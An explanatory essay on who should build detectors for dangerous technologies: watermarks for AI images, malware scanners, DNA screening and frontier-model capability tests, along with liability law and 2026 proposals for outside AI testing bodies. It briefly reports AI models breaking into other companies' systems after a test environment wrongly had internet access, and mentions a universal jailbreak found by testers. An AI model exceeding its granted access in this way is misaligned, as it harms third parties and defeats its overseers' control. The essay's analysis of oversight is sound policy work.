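# Should the developers of a dangerous capability also build its detector?

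## What a detector is, and what it means to build one

A detector is any tool or test that shows whether a hidden danger is present. Examples include a program that checks whether a photograph is fake, a virus scanner, the screen that a DNA manufacturer runs on its orders, and a test of whether an AI model can carry out a cyberattack. Each of these dangers comes from a technology that somebody makes or sells, referred to here as the developer. The question is whether the developer should also build the detector, leave it to an outside party, or divide the work with one. An outside party is a person or body that neither makes the technology nor belongs to anyone who does.

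In one week of November 2025, Google released an image generator, Nano Banana Pro, and its detector, a new function in the company's AI app, Gemini. A user uploads an image and asks whether Google's AI made it, and Gemini looks for SynthID, as Kohli and Richardson (2025) explain in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. SynthID is a watermark, a hidden signal that a generator puts into its output so that a matching detector can recognise it later. Google had by then put it into more than 20 billion items. Google presented the detector in its announcement of the generator, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) followed the same pattern the next summer. The strength of this arrangement is that only Google could have put the signal into Google's images, but it also leaves Google to decide how well the detector works, who may use it and for how long.

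### Detectors in four fields

Most checkers of images, audio and video depend on watermarks, provenance metadata or classifiers. Provenance metadata is a signed record that travels with a file and states what made or edited it, usually in the format of the industry coalition C2PA. Tampering with the record breaks the signature, but a valid record shows only who signed the file, and Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, warn against reading it as proof that the picture is true. A classifier is a model that has learned from examples to tell AI-made items from genuine ones without a planted signal such as a watermark. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, explains that a watermark detector needs the developer's cooperation and covers only that developer's models, while a classifier can work without anyone's cooperation.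 A user who gets no match from Google's watermark checker therefore still has to try every other company's. Classifiers can also help with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, and whose users can sometimes switch off the watermark by deleting a few lines of code. Young and colleagues guess that Microsoft's own classifiers are right about 95% of the time on generators they already know, provided nobody is trying to fool them, and they cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors did much worse.

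Malware is software designed to do harm. A scanner can look for signatures, which are fragments or fingerprints of code that analysts have identified as malicious. This is fast and rarely wrong, but analysts need a sample first, and a small change to the code can prevent a match. So scanners also watch what a program does when it runs. A program that encrypts several hundred documents in a minute and deletes the backups is probably ransomware, even if no analyst has seen it before. Legitimate software sometimes does similar things (backup tools encrypt files too), so watching behaviour causes more false alarms. Most people who write malware are criminals who will not help anyone detect it, so the question of whether the developer should build the detector arises mainly for firms that sell hacking tools legally, for instance to companies that want to test their own defences.

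A laboratory orders synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence as a string of letters, and the supplier makes the molecule. Before making it, the supplier can use screening software to compare the string with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that could contribute to making a pathogen or toxin. The better programs also translate the order into the protein it would encode, because many different strings of DNA yield the same protein, and a customer could otherwise disguise a toxin gene by using a different string. Dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, so a biologist may have to examine a match. Somebody also has to check who the customer is.

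For a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, the detector is a capability evaluation, a test of whether the model can do something dangerous. There is no suspect file to scan or compare with a list, so evaluators might instead test whether the model can break into a practice network. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists skills that such tests should look for, including cyber-offence, deception and the acquisition of weapons. It distinguishes whether a model can do harm from whether it tends to, which calls for other tests. Success at a dangerous task shows that the model can do it, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because users of a released model may find ways of prompting it that the evaluators never thought of.

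### How often a flag is right

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of dangerous or fake items that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless or genuine items that it wrongly flags. The person looking at a flag usually wants to know the chance that the flagged item is dangerous or fake. That chance depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is how common such items are among all the items checked.

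Suppose that 100 of 10,000 items are fake, and that a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 flags, 95 are right, or about 16%. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detecting AI-written text, works through these figures for a pile of essays and then changes only the base rate. If AI wrote half of the essays, 95% of the same detector's flags are right. In general, where p is the share of items that are fake, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate:

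share of flags that are right = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

When p is small, F matters far more than D. If a detector caught all 100 of the fakes in the table at the same false-positive rate, still only 17% of its flags would be right. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) considers a detector that catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags only 1% of genuine items. At the same base rate, about 48% of its flags are right. This effect can change which of two tools is better to use. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single image detector with an ensemble, which merges the scores of several. At a base rate of 1%, about 57% of the single detector's flags would be right, compared with only 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was more than nine times as high.

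A vendor can truthfully advertise a 95% detection rate for a tool that, in a school where few pupils cheat, flags five innocent pupils for every guilty one. The same problem affects malware scanners and DNA screens, which check large numbers of items, nearly all of them harmless. It affects capability evaluations less, because developers release few frontier models, experts can review each result by hand, and the most serious error is passing a dangerous model.

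### Six jobs under one name

People who want a company to "build the detector" usually have several jobs in mind. Somebody has to supply what detection needs, make the tool, set its threshold, run it, test it, and publish the result or act on it. One organisation can do all six, but they can quite easily be split among several, and an argument for giving the developer one job may not justify giving it another.

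Detectors need different things in different fields. A watermark detector needs a signal that must be embedded when the generator makes the image. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) base much of their argument in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* on this requirement. They expect fakes to become too good for detectors that examine only the content, and conclude that whoever builds the generator is responsible for workable detection. A classifier or a malware signature needs samples, which outsiders can often collect themselves. A capability evaluation needs access to the model, which only the developer can grant before release.

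The maker of the tool can be yet another party. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, now embeds a signal in material from its own generators using SynthID, a technique from its rival Google, according to an overview of detection tools from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU).

Many detectors produce a score and flag an item when its score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold means catching more fakes but also accusing more innocent people. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common fakes are, and the toolmaker may know neither. *Fusion Under Component Failure* advises detector users to work out thresholds from their own base rate, so the toolmaker would not set them. In a capability evaluation, the threshold is the pass mark, such as the number of practice networks a model may break into before it counts as dangerous.

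Whoever runs a detector decides who can query it, and a forger with unlimited access can keep altering an image until the detector no longer flags it. Young and colleagues distinguish watermarks that only a small group, such as a company's own staff, can check from those that a company licenses to trusted parties, such as journalists, and those that anyone can check. Srinivasan considers having a watermark-checking service run either by the developer or by a trusted non-profit modelled on ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. A non-profit might need the developer's secrets, and developers would want firm guarantees before sharing them. But a non-profit could keep the service running for images still in circulation after their developer went out of business.

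Testing a detector means measuring its errors on items that its makers did not use to build it. Knott and colleagues would put that principle in the rules but let those who interpret the law set the acceptable level of error, since attackers and detectors both improve. Outsiders can sometimes run such tests without asking permission. For example, in the Reuters analysis *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, Vyas and Davis (2026) ran cropped images from Meta's generator through Meta's checker.

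A detector's result changes nothing until somebody publishes it or acts on it. A DNA supplier can refuse an order and a social media platform can label a picture, usually at little cost. But for frontier models, Shevlane and colleagues hold that a sufficiently worrying result should delay a training run or pause one already under way, which is expensive for the company that ran the test.

### What the developer knows and what it stands to lose

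That expense creates a conflict of interest, which exists when whoever judges a matter stands to gain from one of the answers. If a company has promised investors a June launch and its model fails the company's safety test in May, the company has a strong reason to reconsider the test. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) object in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the companies racing to build the most powerful models also evaluate them, decide what counts as passing and determine what the public should hear about failures. This conflict of interest is a reason to take such jobs away from the developer.

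One reason to leave detection to the developers is information asymmetry, where one party knows things relevant to a decision that others can't easily find out. An outsider who sees a model fail at a hacking task may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the skill or the task was badly posed. Someone who helped train the model is more likely to know. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that there is "no substitute" for a developer's internal evaluation, because its researchers know the model's design and have deeper access than outsiders get as ordinary customers. Many of them worked for AI developers, but their point about access doesn't depend on that.

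In the summer of 2026, the AI company Anthropic went through its records and discovered break-ins at three other companies. Its own models had carried them out months before, because a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. Freedman and Hadfield stress that the public learned of this only because Anthropic chose to disclose it. They are right, but the records that revealed the break-ins were also Anthropic's, and an outside evaluator without them would have had little evidence to work with.

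People who weigh these two considerations differently hold three positions. Knott and colleagues put the duty on the developer. They argue that no organisation should release a generator to the public until it has demonstrated a reliable detector for the generator's output, and that anyone should be able to use the detector for free. Freedman and Hadfield want the verdict to come from independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the government to check whether an AI developer controls its risks adequately. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would divide the work. The developer would give outside auditors deeper access than a customer gets, including to internal records, staff and training details, and the auditors would choose their own measures and reach their own conclusions.

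## The case for making the developer build it

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) first proposed requiring developers to supply detectors. Their July report for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, was titled *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*. The group, which included the prominent AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, revised the proposal that October. The rule would cover generators intended for public use. It would exempt models that a company uses only internally and the many apps built on another company's model, because that model's detector would also work on their output, so the duty would fall on fairly few companies. The detectors would be free and public, but they would limit repeated queries to make it harder for forgers to practise against them.

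Supporters argue that developers have created a new problem, since readers and viewers can no longer tell whether a person or a machine made what they see. As generators improve, reliable detection will depend on signals planted in the output or records kept of it. Only the developer can supply these, and it has to start before any output leaves the company. Without a detector, teachers, editors and voters must deal with the harm from a product that somebody else profits from. They conclude that the law should make a working detector a condition of release. Knott and colleagues compare this requirement with food labelling, where the law makes manufacturers list ingredients because buyers need the information and can't easily get it for themselves.

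### Signals and records

The proposal allows any method that works. A developer could plant a watermark, look for statistical patterns in the output, or keep a private log of everything its model generates. Knott and colleagues think the log deserves more attention. When a teacher submits an essay, the detector searches the log for close matches, much as a plagiarism checker searches published work. A student can often destroy a text watermark with paraphrasing software, but the meaning survives, so a search of the log may still find the original. But the company has to store whatever its users generate, including things they would rather keep private.

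A developer also knows how an item was produced. In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) consider someone who writes a text and asks a chatbot to tidy it up. The developer can see the original request and leave the result out of its log, whereas an outside classifier has only the finished text.

However, the same paper describes some detectors that outsiders built for images from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight generator, as impressively reliable. But once an outsider has found a difference between generated and genuine images, a developer or forger can train the next generator to remove it. A planted signal doesn't depend on the generator's mistakes, so it can still work as generated images become more realistic, though people can attack it in other ways.

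Each developer's tool recognises only the output of that developer's generators, but Knott and colleagues argue that a single service could query the detectors of all the popular generators and combine the answers. A company, a non-profit, an international regulator or the developers themselves could run it. The service would miss content from obscure generators, but Knott and colleagues expect a few systems to dominate the market.

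Combining detectors also combines their mistakes. If a service queries k detectors, each with false-positive rate F, and their errors are independent, then:

chance of wrongly flagging a genuine item = 1 − (1 − F)^k

With ten detectors and a false-positive rate of 1% each, the service wrongly flags almost 10% of genuine items. If 1% of all items are fake and each detector catches 90% of the fakes from its own generator, only about 9% of the service's flags are right, compared with 48% for a single detector used where all the fakes come from its own generator. If each developer cut its detector's false-positive rate to 0.1%, the combined rate would fall to about 1%. A detector that looks acceptable when its developer tests it alone may therefore be too inaccurate to combine with others.

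### Who would have to use the detector

A detector doesn't help people who never think to check, so in 2024 Knott and colleagues considered the organisations that spread content. They expect schools and many employers to adopt reliable detectors without being required to, because their reputations depend on knowing who did the work. Newspapers and broadcasters have a similar motive, but Knott and colleagues think they also have a moral duty to check everything they publish and label what AI made, and want lawmakers to consider making that duty a legal requirement.

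Social media companies depend less on being trusted, so the proposal would require them by law to scan every post. They would label AI-made posts, reduce the reach of accounts that publish them in bulk for advertising money, and report how many they find. Users could choose not to see AI-made posts. Search engines would leave out websites that pass off large amounts of AI-generated material as human work.

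Scanning on this scale would expose many innocent people to false accusations, so the paper gives priority to keeping false positives low. It also calls for platforms to warn users whenever no reliable detector is available, since a missing label then means nothing. Under this plan, the developer supplies the detector, but other organisations run it and act on its results.

### Using the release as leverage

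A company has a strong reason to finish whatever the law requires before it can launch a product. It can also use the time before launch to prepare, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing by giving defenders early access to a model that could find software flaws. The July 2023 report's precedent for content detectors is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages between February and November 2019. OpenAI and outside partners used the time to study, among other things, whether people or classifiers could recognise the model's text. People did badly, while classifiers were about 95% accurate on texts of around 200 words. The classifiers' accuracy fell as low as 74% when the text came from a version of the full model adapted to a particular subject.

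GPT-2's staged release shows that a developer can study detection before a launch. It is weaker evidence that the detector will be good enough, because most of the text that even a 95% accurate detector flags can be human-written if machine-written text is rare. OpenAI never made a reliable detector a condition of release, and it didn't repeat the staged process for GPT-3 or later models.

Developers have some reasons of their own to build detectors. A model that trains indiscriminately on its own output gets worse, a problem known as model collapse, so a company wants to keep that output out of its training data. But it can do this with a private tool. Knott and colleagues cite a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had developed a detector for ChatGPT's text that was 99.9% effective on long enough passages, but had held it back for two years. One obstacle was that nearly 30% of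 ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use it less if it had reliable detection and a rival didn't. A rule that bound every company would remove most of that disadvantage, which is perhaps the best practical argument for compulsion.

A company that has to provide a detector, but gains nothing from a good one, will tend to build the cheapest one that passes. Knott and colleagues try to prevent this by having the law specify a result instead of a technique. A company couldn't comply just by adding a watermark. It would have to show that its detector was reliable "in the current adversarial context", meaning against the tricks forgers use at the time. The July report also expresses hope that companies will compete to build better detectors.

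This reply works only if someone other than the developer decides what counts as reliable. Forgers will also keep looking for ways around the detector after the model launches, so a regulator would need some power over the company after the launch as well as before it. The EU and California have since adopted versions of the idea, so its supporters can now cite actual rules as well as theory.

### The cheapest way to prevent harm

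Lawyers and economists have a more general argument for putting the duty on developers. They hold that when a harm occurs, the law should make whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", pay for it. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) used the idea in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, an early argument for holding such parties liable even without proof that they were careless.

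Suppose fakes from one generator do $10 million of harm a year. The developer could halve this by spending $1 million on watermarks and account records, while social media companies would have to spend $4 million on classifiers to do the same. The victims can do nothing to reduce the harm. If the developer has to pay for the harm, it will spend $1 million to save itself $5 million, and the total cost of harm and prevention falls from $10 million to $6 million. If the social media companies have to pay instead, the total falls only to $9 million.

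The law review article *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) applies this reasoning to sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people. The people who make them are hard to identify and are often teenagers who couldn't pay damages. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects social media companies from liability for what their users post. That leaves the companies that make the generators, which profit from their products, know about the misuse and can change the design.

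One proposal is for courts to treat companies that make AI image generators like other manufacturers. Under American product liability law, a product can have a design defect if it lacks a safety measure that would have been worth its cost. Under the proposal, a generator would be defective if anyone could use it to make sexual images of a real person instantly, anonymously and untraceably. One remedy is a watermark that identifies the user as well as marking the image as AI-made. Synthesia, which makes AI video, already keeps a record of every video its system creates. Another remedy is to stop users from uploading photographs as a basis for sexual images. A developer that took such precautions would escape liability even if someone got round them, while one that didn't might have to compensate victims or give up its profits.

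Such lawsuits would face several obstacles. American courts haven't settled whether software is a product, although a federal court in Florida treated the chatbot app Character.AI as one in 2025. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would settle the matter for frontier models by classifying them as products and their developers as manufacturers. Courts are also reluctant to award damages for emotional harm without physical injury. When a political deepfake misleads voters, it may be unclear who can sue.

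A more basic objection is that the user does the wrong, not the developer. In the online discussion of *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, one contributor argues that a manufacturer can guard against users' mistakes with a single design change, which spares all of them the effort of constant care. Malicious users, the contributor adds, adapt to whatever the manufacturer does, and could avoid the harm without effort by behaving decently. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues answer that someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground can be liable even though a child pulls the trigger.

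Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, draws on a US Supreme Court case about turbines. The court held that their manufacturer could have a duty to warn of the danger from asbestos, even though others had added it after the sale. She suggests that the makers of an image generator might likewise have to act when they learn that users are retraining it on images of child abuse. The comparison is imperfect, because the turbines needed the asbestos parts to work as intended, whereas no image generator needs abusive images. The objection about malice is strongest for skilled forgers, who will keep looking for a way round any safeguard. It is weaker for a pupil, who may not make an image if he knows that it can be traced to his account.

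Liability could also make frontier AI developers less willing to investigate and disclose poorly understood risks, as Ramakrishnan predicts in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Sharkey expects nearly the opposite, arguing from the example of medicines, where lawsuits uncover unknown hazards and give manufacturers a reason to keep testing. Which of them is right probably depends on how well known the danger is. Sexual deepfakes are well known, so a developer gains little by not looking for them. But if a company tests a frontier model for an unfamiliar danger and finds it, the result could be used against the company in court. The liability argument is therefore stronger for watermarks than for capability evaluations.

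The cheapest-preventer argument also shows only who should be responsible, and the responsible party needn't build the detector itself. A developer facing lawsuits might buy a detector from a specialist, or prevent the harmful images so effectively that it hardly needed one. Knott and colleagues would let a developer work with other groups to meet its duty, and they suggest open-source tools and public research money to keep costs down for smaller companies.

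### Developers who ignore the duty

Some developers will not comply, and some users will remove whatever a compliant developer puts in. Open-weight models make both problems worse. Knott and colleagues would apply the same rule to these models but concede that enforcement would be harder. They note that most open-weight models are modified versions of a few well-known ones. If the original has a detector and its licence requires modified versions to keep it, many of those versions may comply. They add that developers could make the relevant code hard to find and remove, and that regulators would notice any model that became popular. They don't expect state-backed propagandists to comply, and would leave them to the police.

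By 2024, Knott and colleagues wanted regulation to stop developers from releasing the weights of new frontier models. That would help detection but harm everyone who uses such models legitimately, and it would do nothing about the copies people already have. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues ask for less. They would consider a developer's duty met if its licence forbade users to remove the safeguards, even if some users did so anyway.

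They can accept this because they aim for what they call friction, small obstacles that put off people who act on impulse. They predict that friction would deter the vast majority of people who make sexual deepfakes, but they offer no measurements. That is plausible for teenagers using a popular app, but much less so for an organised propaganda campaign, whose members have the time and skill to use a generator without safeguards. Every compliant developer's detector would correctly find no match for the resulting fakes, so catching them takes a tool that works without the help of the generator's developer.

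## The case for leaving it to someone else

Some people want the detector to come from outside because a developer makes money if its product is judged safe. They hold that the developer shouldn't make that judgment, even if it could build a perfectly good detector.

### The argument for an outside verdict

Freedman, who runs the AI policy organisation Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, made this argument about frontier AI in August 2026. Their starting point is that the public learned of the break-ins by Anthropic's models only because the company disclosed them. They say the same of a break-in by OpenAI's models. That is a little too strong, because by their own account the victim's security team had noticed something suspicious.

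A company that reports on its own model also chooses the test and the pass mark, so more disclosure wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose two companies each report that their model failed to break into a practice network. One gave its model ten attempts and the other a thousand. The reports look alike, but the second is much better evidence of safety. Freedman and Hadfield conclude that nobody outside a company can tell whether its safety practices are excellent or mediocre. Insurers can't either, which is one reason there is hardly any insurance against catastrophic AI risks.

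They end by comparing developers with companies in other industries. Boeing wouldn't be the only one to decide whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly, drug companies don't have the final say on their clinical trials, and public companies don't sign off their own accounts. This is all true, but drug companies run most of their own trials, and companies draw up their own accounts before an auditor sees them. The comparison is therefore a better argument for having someone else set the pass mark and judge the results than for having someone else run the tests. It also assumes that this separation works in those industries, and its recent record in cars and aircraft is mixed.

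### Volkswagen and the road tests

In the United States, carmakers test their own new models for pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency retests a sample. Both tests run the car through a fixed routine on rollers in a laboratory. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised this routine from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road.

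In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published a study that exposed the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had commissioned them to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them on rollers.

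Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a repair that didn't fix the problem. It confessed only in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels. The software was in about 482,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

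This is a very clear case of a company cheating on a test of its own product and outsiders catching it. But California's regulator was an outsider too, and its laboratory passed the cars. The researchers succeeded because they measured the cars in conditions that the software didn't recognise as a test. They also didn't need Volkswagen's permission, since anyone can buy or rent a car, whereas outsiders need the developer's permission to test a frontier model before its release. Volkswagen didn't confess until sixteen months after their study, when a regulator was about to stop it from selling cars.

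### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. American law lets the agency delegate much of the work of checking designs to the manufacturer's own employees. By November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. It certified the plane in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

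In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had experienced this kind of failure in a simulator in 2012. The pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. At least four of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of this, and none told the agency. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39% of the respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure.

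During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the plane's horizontal tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn found out about the change only after the first crash. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived that group and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and victims' families.

So the industry that Freedman and Hadfield cite for separating roles had largely stopped doing so in practice. That supports their warning about incentives, but it also shows why it is hard to keep outside verdicts independent. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. After the crashes, Congress tightened the rules on delegation but didn't abolish it.

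### What the heads of the AI companies propose

Freedman and Hadfield would give the job to private verifiers licensed by the government. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would do the same. The heads of three leading AI companies have each proposed a different outside body.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an AI standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers at the industry's expense, supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, then test those models for signs of deception and for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology. It would work with federal agencies and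 national laboratories on matters of national security. Hassabis told Axios that independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved themselves, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Bengio, who helped to write the proposal that developers should supply detectors for their own generators, sees the practical case for a voluntary start. But he wants a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory, as Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?*

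The body would initially write its tests in consultation with the companies. Hassabis wants it to move later to held-out tests, which the companies haven't seen, because a developer can tune a model to do well on a test it knows. Volkswagen's software was an extreme version of this. Until then, the companies would help write the tests for their own models, which is close to what Freedman and Hadfield object to. They say explicitly that they don't want an industry-run body.

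FINRA's own record is not especially encouraging. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted" to warn off investors. FINRA labeled none, while SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG isn't neutral, since it advises law firms that handle securities disputes, but it's hard to explain the gap by that alone.

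Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked for something stricter in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft and wants regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research, which could make the other dangers arrive sooner. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

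Under Amodei's plan, either a government agency or private organisations could run the tests. The government would authorise any private organisations and inspect their work. In either case, the government could block a model, but only over those four dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism. Journalists call the plan an "FAA for AI", which suggests that federal employees would do the testing, but the FAA let Boeing's employees do most of the checking on the 737 MAX. Amodei's plan avoids the same arrangement only if "third party" excludes people on the developer's payroll.

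Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international body, and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under agreements with the countries concerned. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, his American-led forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and those that didn't comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Unlike a purely American tester, the forum would deal with a foreign government that built a dangerous model for its own use and never tried to sell it in the United States. But governments would have to reach an agreement before the forum could certify anybody.

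All three men run companies that these bodies would judge. Their support might reflect real worry, and it is some evidence that outside testing is workable, since they know what it would involve. But their companies have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complicated approval process, and critics quoted by Axios fear rules that would protect them from competition by start-ups and open-source developers.

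### What the June 2026 order provides

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a role in testing frontier models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) described it as encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. The wording in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is weaker than that description.

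Under the order, a developer may voluntarily give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These partners are a chosen group of outside organisations, which may get the model well before the public does. The order does not set how long their early access lasts. It also explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

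The tests cover only cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the order doesn't require them to tell the public anything. An outside party therefore does two of a detector's jobs, setting the threshold and running the test, but a bad result has no consequence under the order.

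Later that month, the government acted on its worries in another way, using export controls to freeze Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then initially limited GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the government, hoping to avoid the same treatment. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the United States had shown that it could stop a model, but hadn't settled who should decide or what evidence should be enough. The government, an outside party, was now judging the models without a published test or pass mark.

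In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the order called for, but it declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. A coalition asked for its release the next month. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see the framework before writing its own rules, and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews of AI models. Freedman and Hadfield's complaint about AI companies, that outsiders can't judge a test they aren't allowed to see, also applies to the government.

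### Where the proposals stand

At the start of December 2026, all three plans were still proposals. Hassabis had hoped his standards body would be at work before the end of the year, and for a time that seemed likely. In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with help from the Treasury Secretary, in which the SEC would supervise the new body. By September, under the Treasury's version, the body would report to a Treasury official instead, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*.

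On 29 September the White House announced a looser accord, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models, bring in outside assessors and have a board committee review the findings. It has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and he still opposes legislation. Altman's forum doesn't exist, and Trump's opposition leaves Amodei's plan without the law it needs, although the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has also called for an office that could block a release.

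The accord doesn't define who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that a company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, agree to leave the largest risks out of the assessment, and still keep its promise. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord.

A federal agency would have a different problem with independence. Gadinis explains that the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. A regulator might be independent of the AI companies and still pass or block a model because the President wanted it to. Gadinis would rather have an independent board write the standards and outside auditors check that companies follow them, as happens in accounting. His history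 of international accounting standards suggests that creating such a board could be slow. Accountants set up the first committee in 1973, and it didn't become independent of the profession until 2001, under pressure from the SEC.

### Who has the skill to test a frontier model?

Even a well-designed body needs people who can do the work, and the most serious objection to outside testing is that these people mostly work for the developers. A tester has to get the best performance out of a model, since a clumsy test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Developers pay their researchers for the same skill. Anyone good enough to test a frontier model can probably get a job building one, with better pay and more computing power. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider such people the scarcest resource a new body would need. Trump made a cruder version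 of the point after the September meeting, when he told reporters that the models were too complex for outsiders to get into easily.

Recruiting from the companies brings back the conflict of interest. The Commerce Department has a small testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice to lead the center because he had once worked for Anthropic, and the next director resigned after about three months. But barring people from the industry from judging it would exclude many of those qualified to do so.

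Freedman and Hadfield concede that most of the expertise is inside the companies today, but they argue that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, already have much of what is needed, as do cybersecurity and audit firms. They think independent work lacks steady demand, which a law could create. Some evidence supports their optimism. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. This shows that outsiders can find serious faults that a developer has missed, but not that they could be trusted to certify a model as safe, which would require them to notice every serious danger.

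Audit firms are a weaker part of the reply. Desai, who runs one, says that assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and records, while technical evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them. Neither can automatically do the other's job, so a long list of firms may include few that can test a model's ability to hack.

Money would help. Hassabis wants the industry to give his body enough to hire world-class staff and buy the computing power for large tests, though the companies might expect something in return. Nguyen and colleagues would make evaluation a profession with its own career path. The government would pay for students' training in exchange for a period of service, and conflict-of-interest rules would stop people from using the job to get into an AI company. The companies could lend engineers to build testing tools for every evaluator to use,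 but they would not fund the work of defining what counts as safe. This is sensible, but training people takes years, and the skills required change with each generation of models.

The developers' skill also has limits. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Benchmarks become less useful over time, results come without proper estimates of their uncertainty, and models change after they are tested. People who are very good at building models may therefore be only somewhat better than outsiders at measuring the danger, and they have no special expertise in deciding how much danger the public should accept. Their skill is a good reason to want their help with the tests, but not to let them choose the pass mark.

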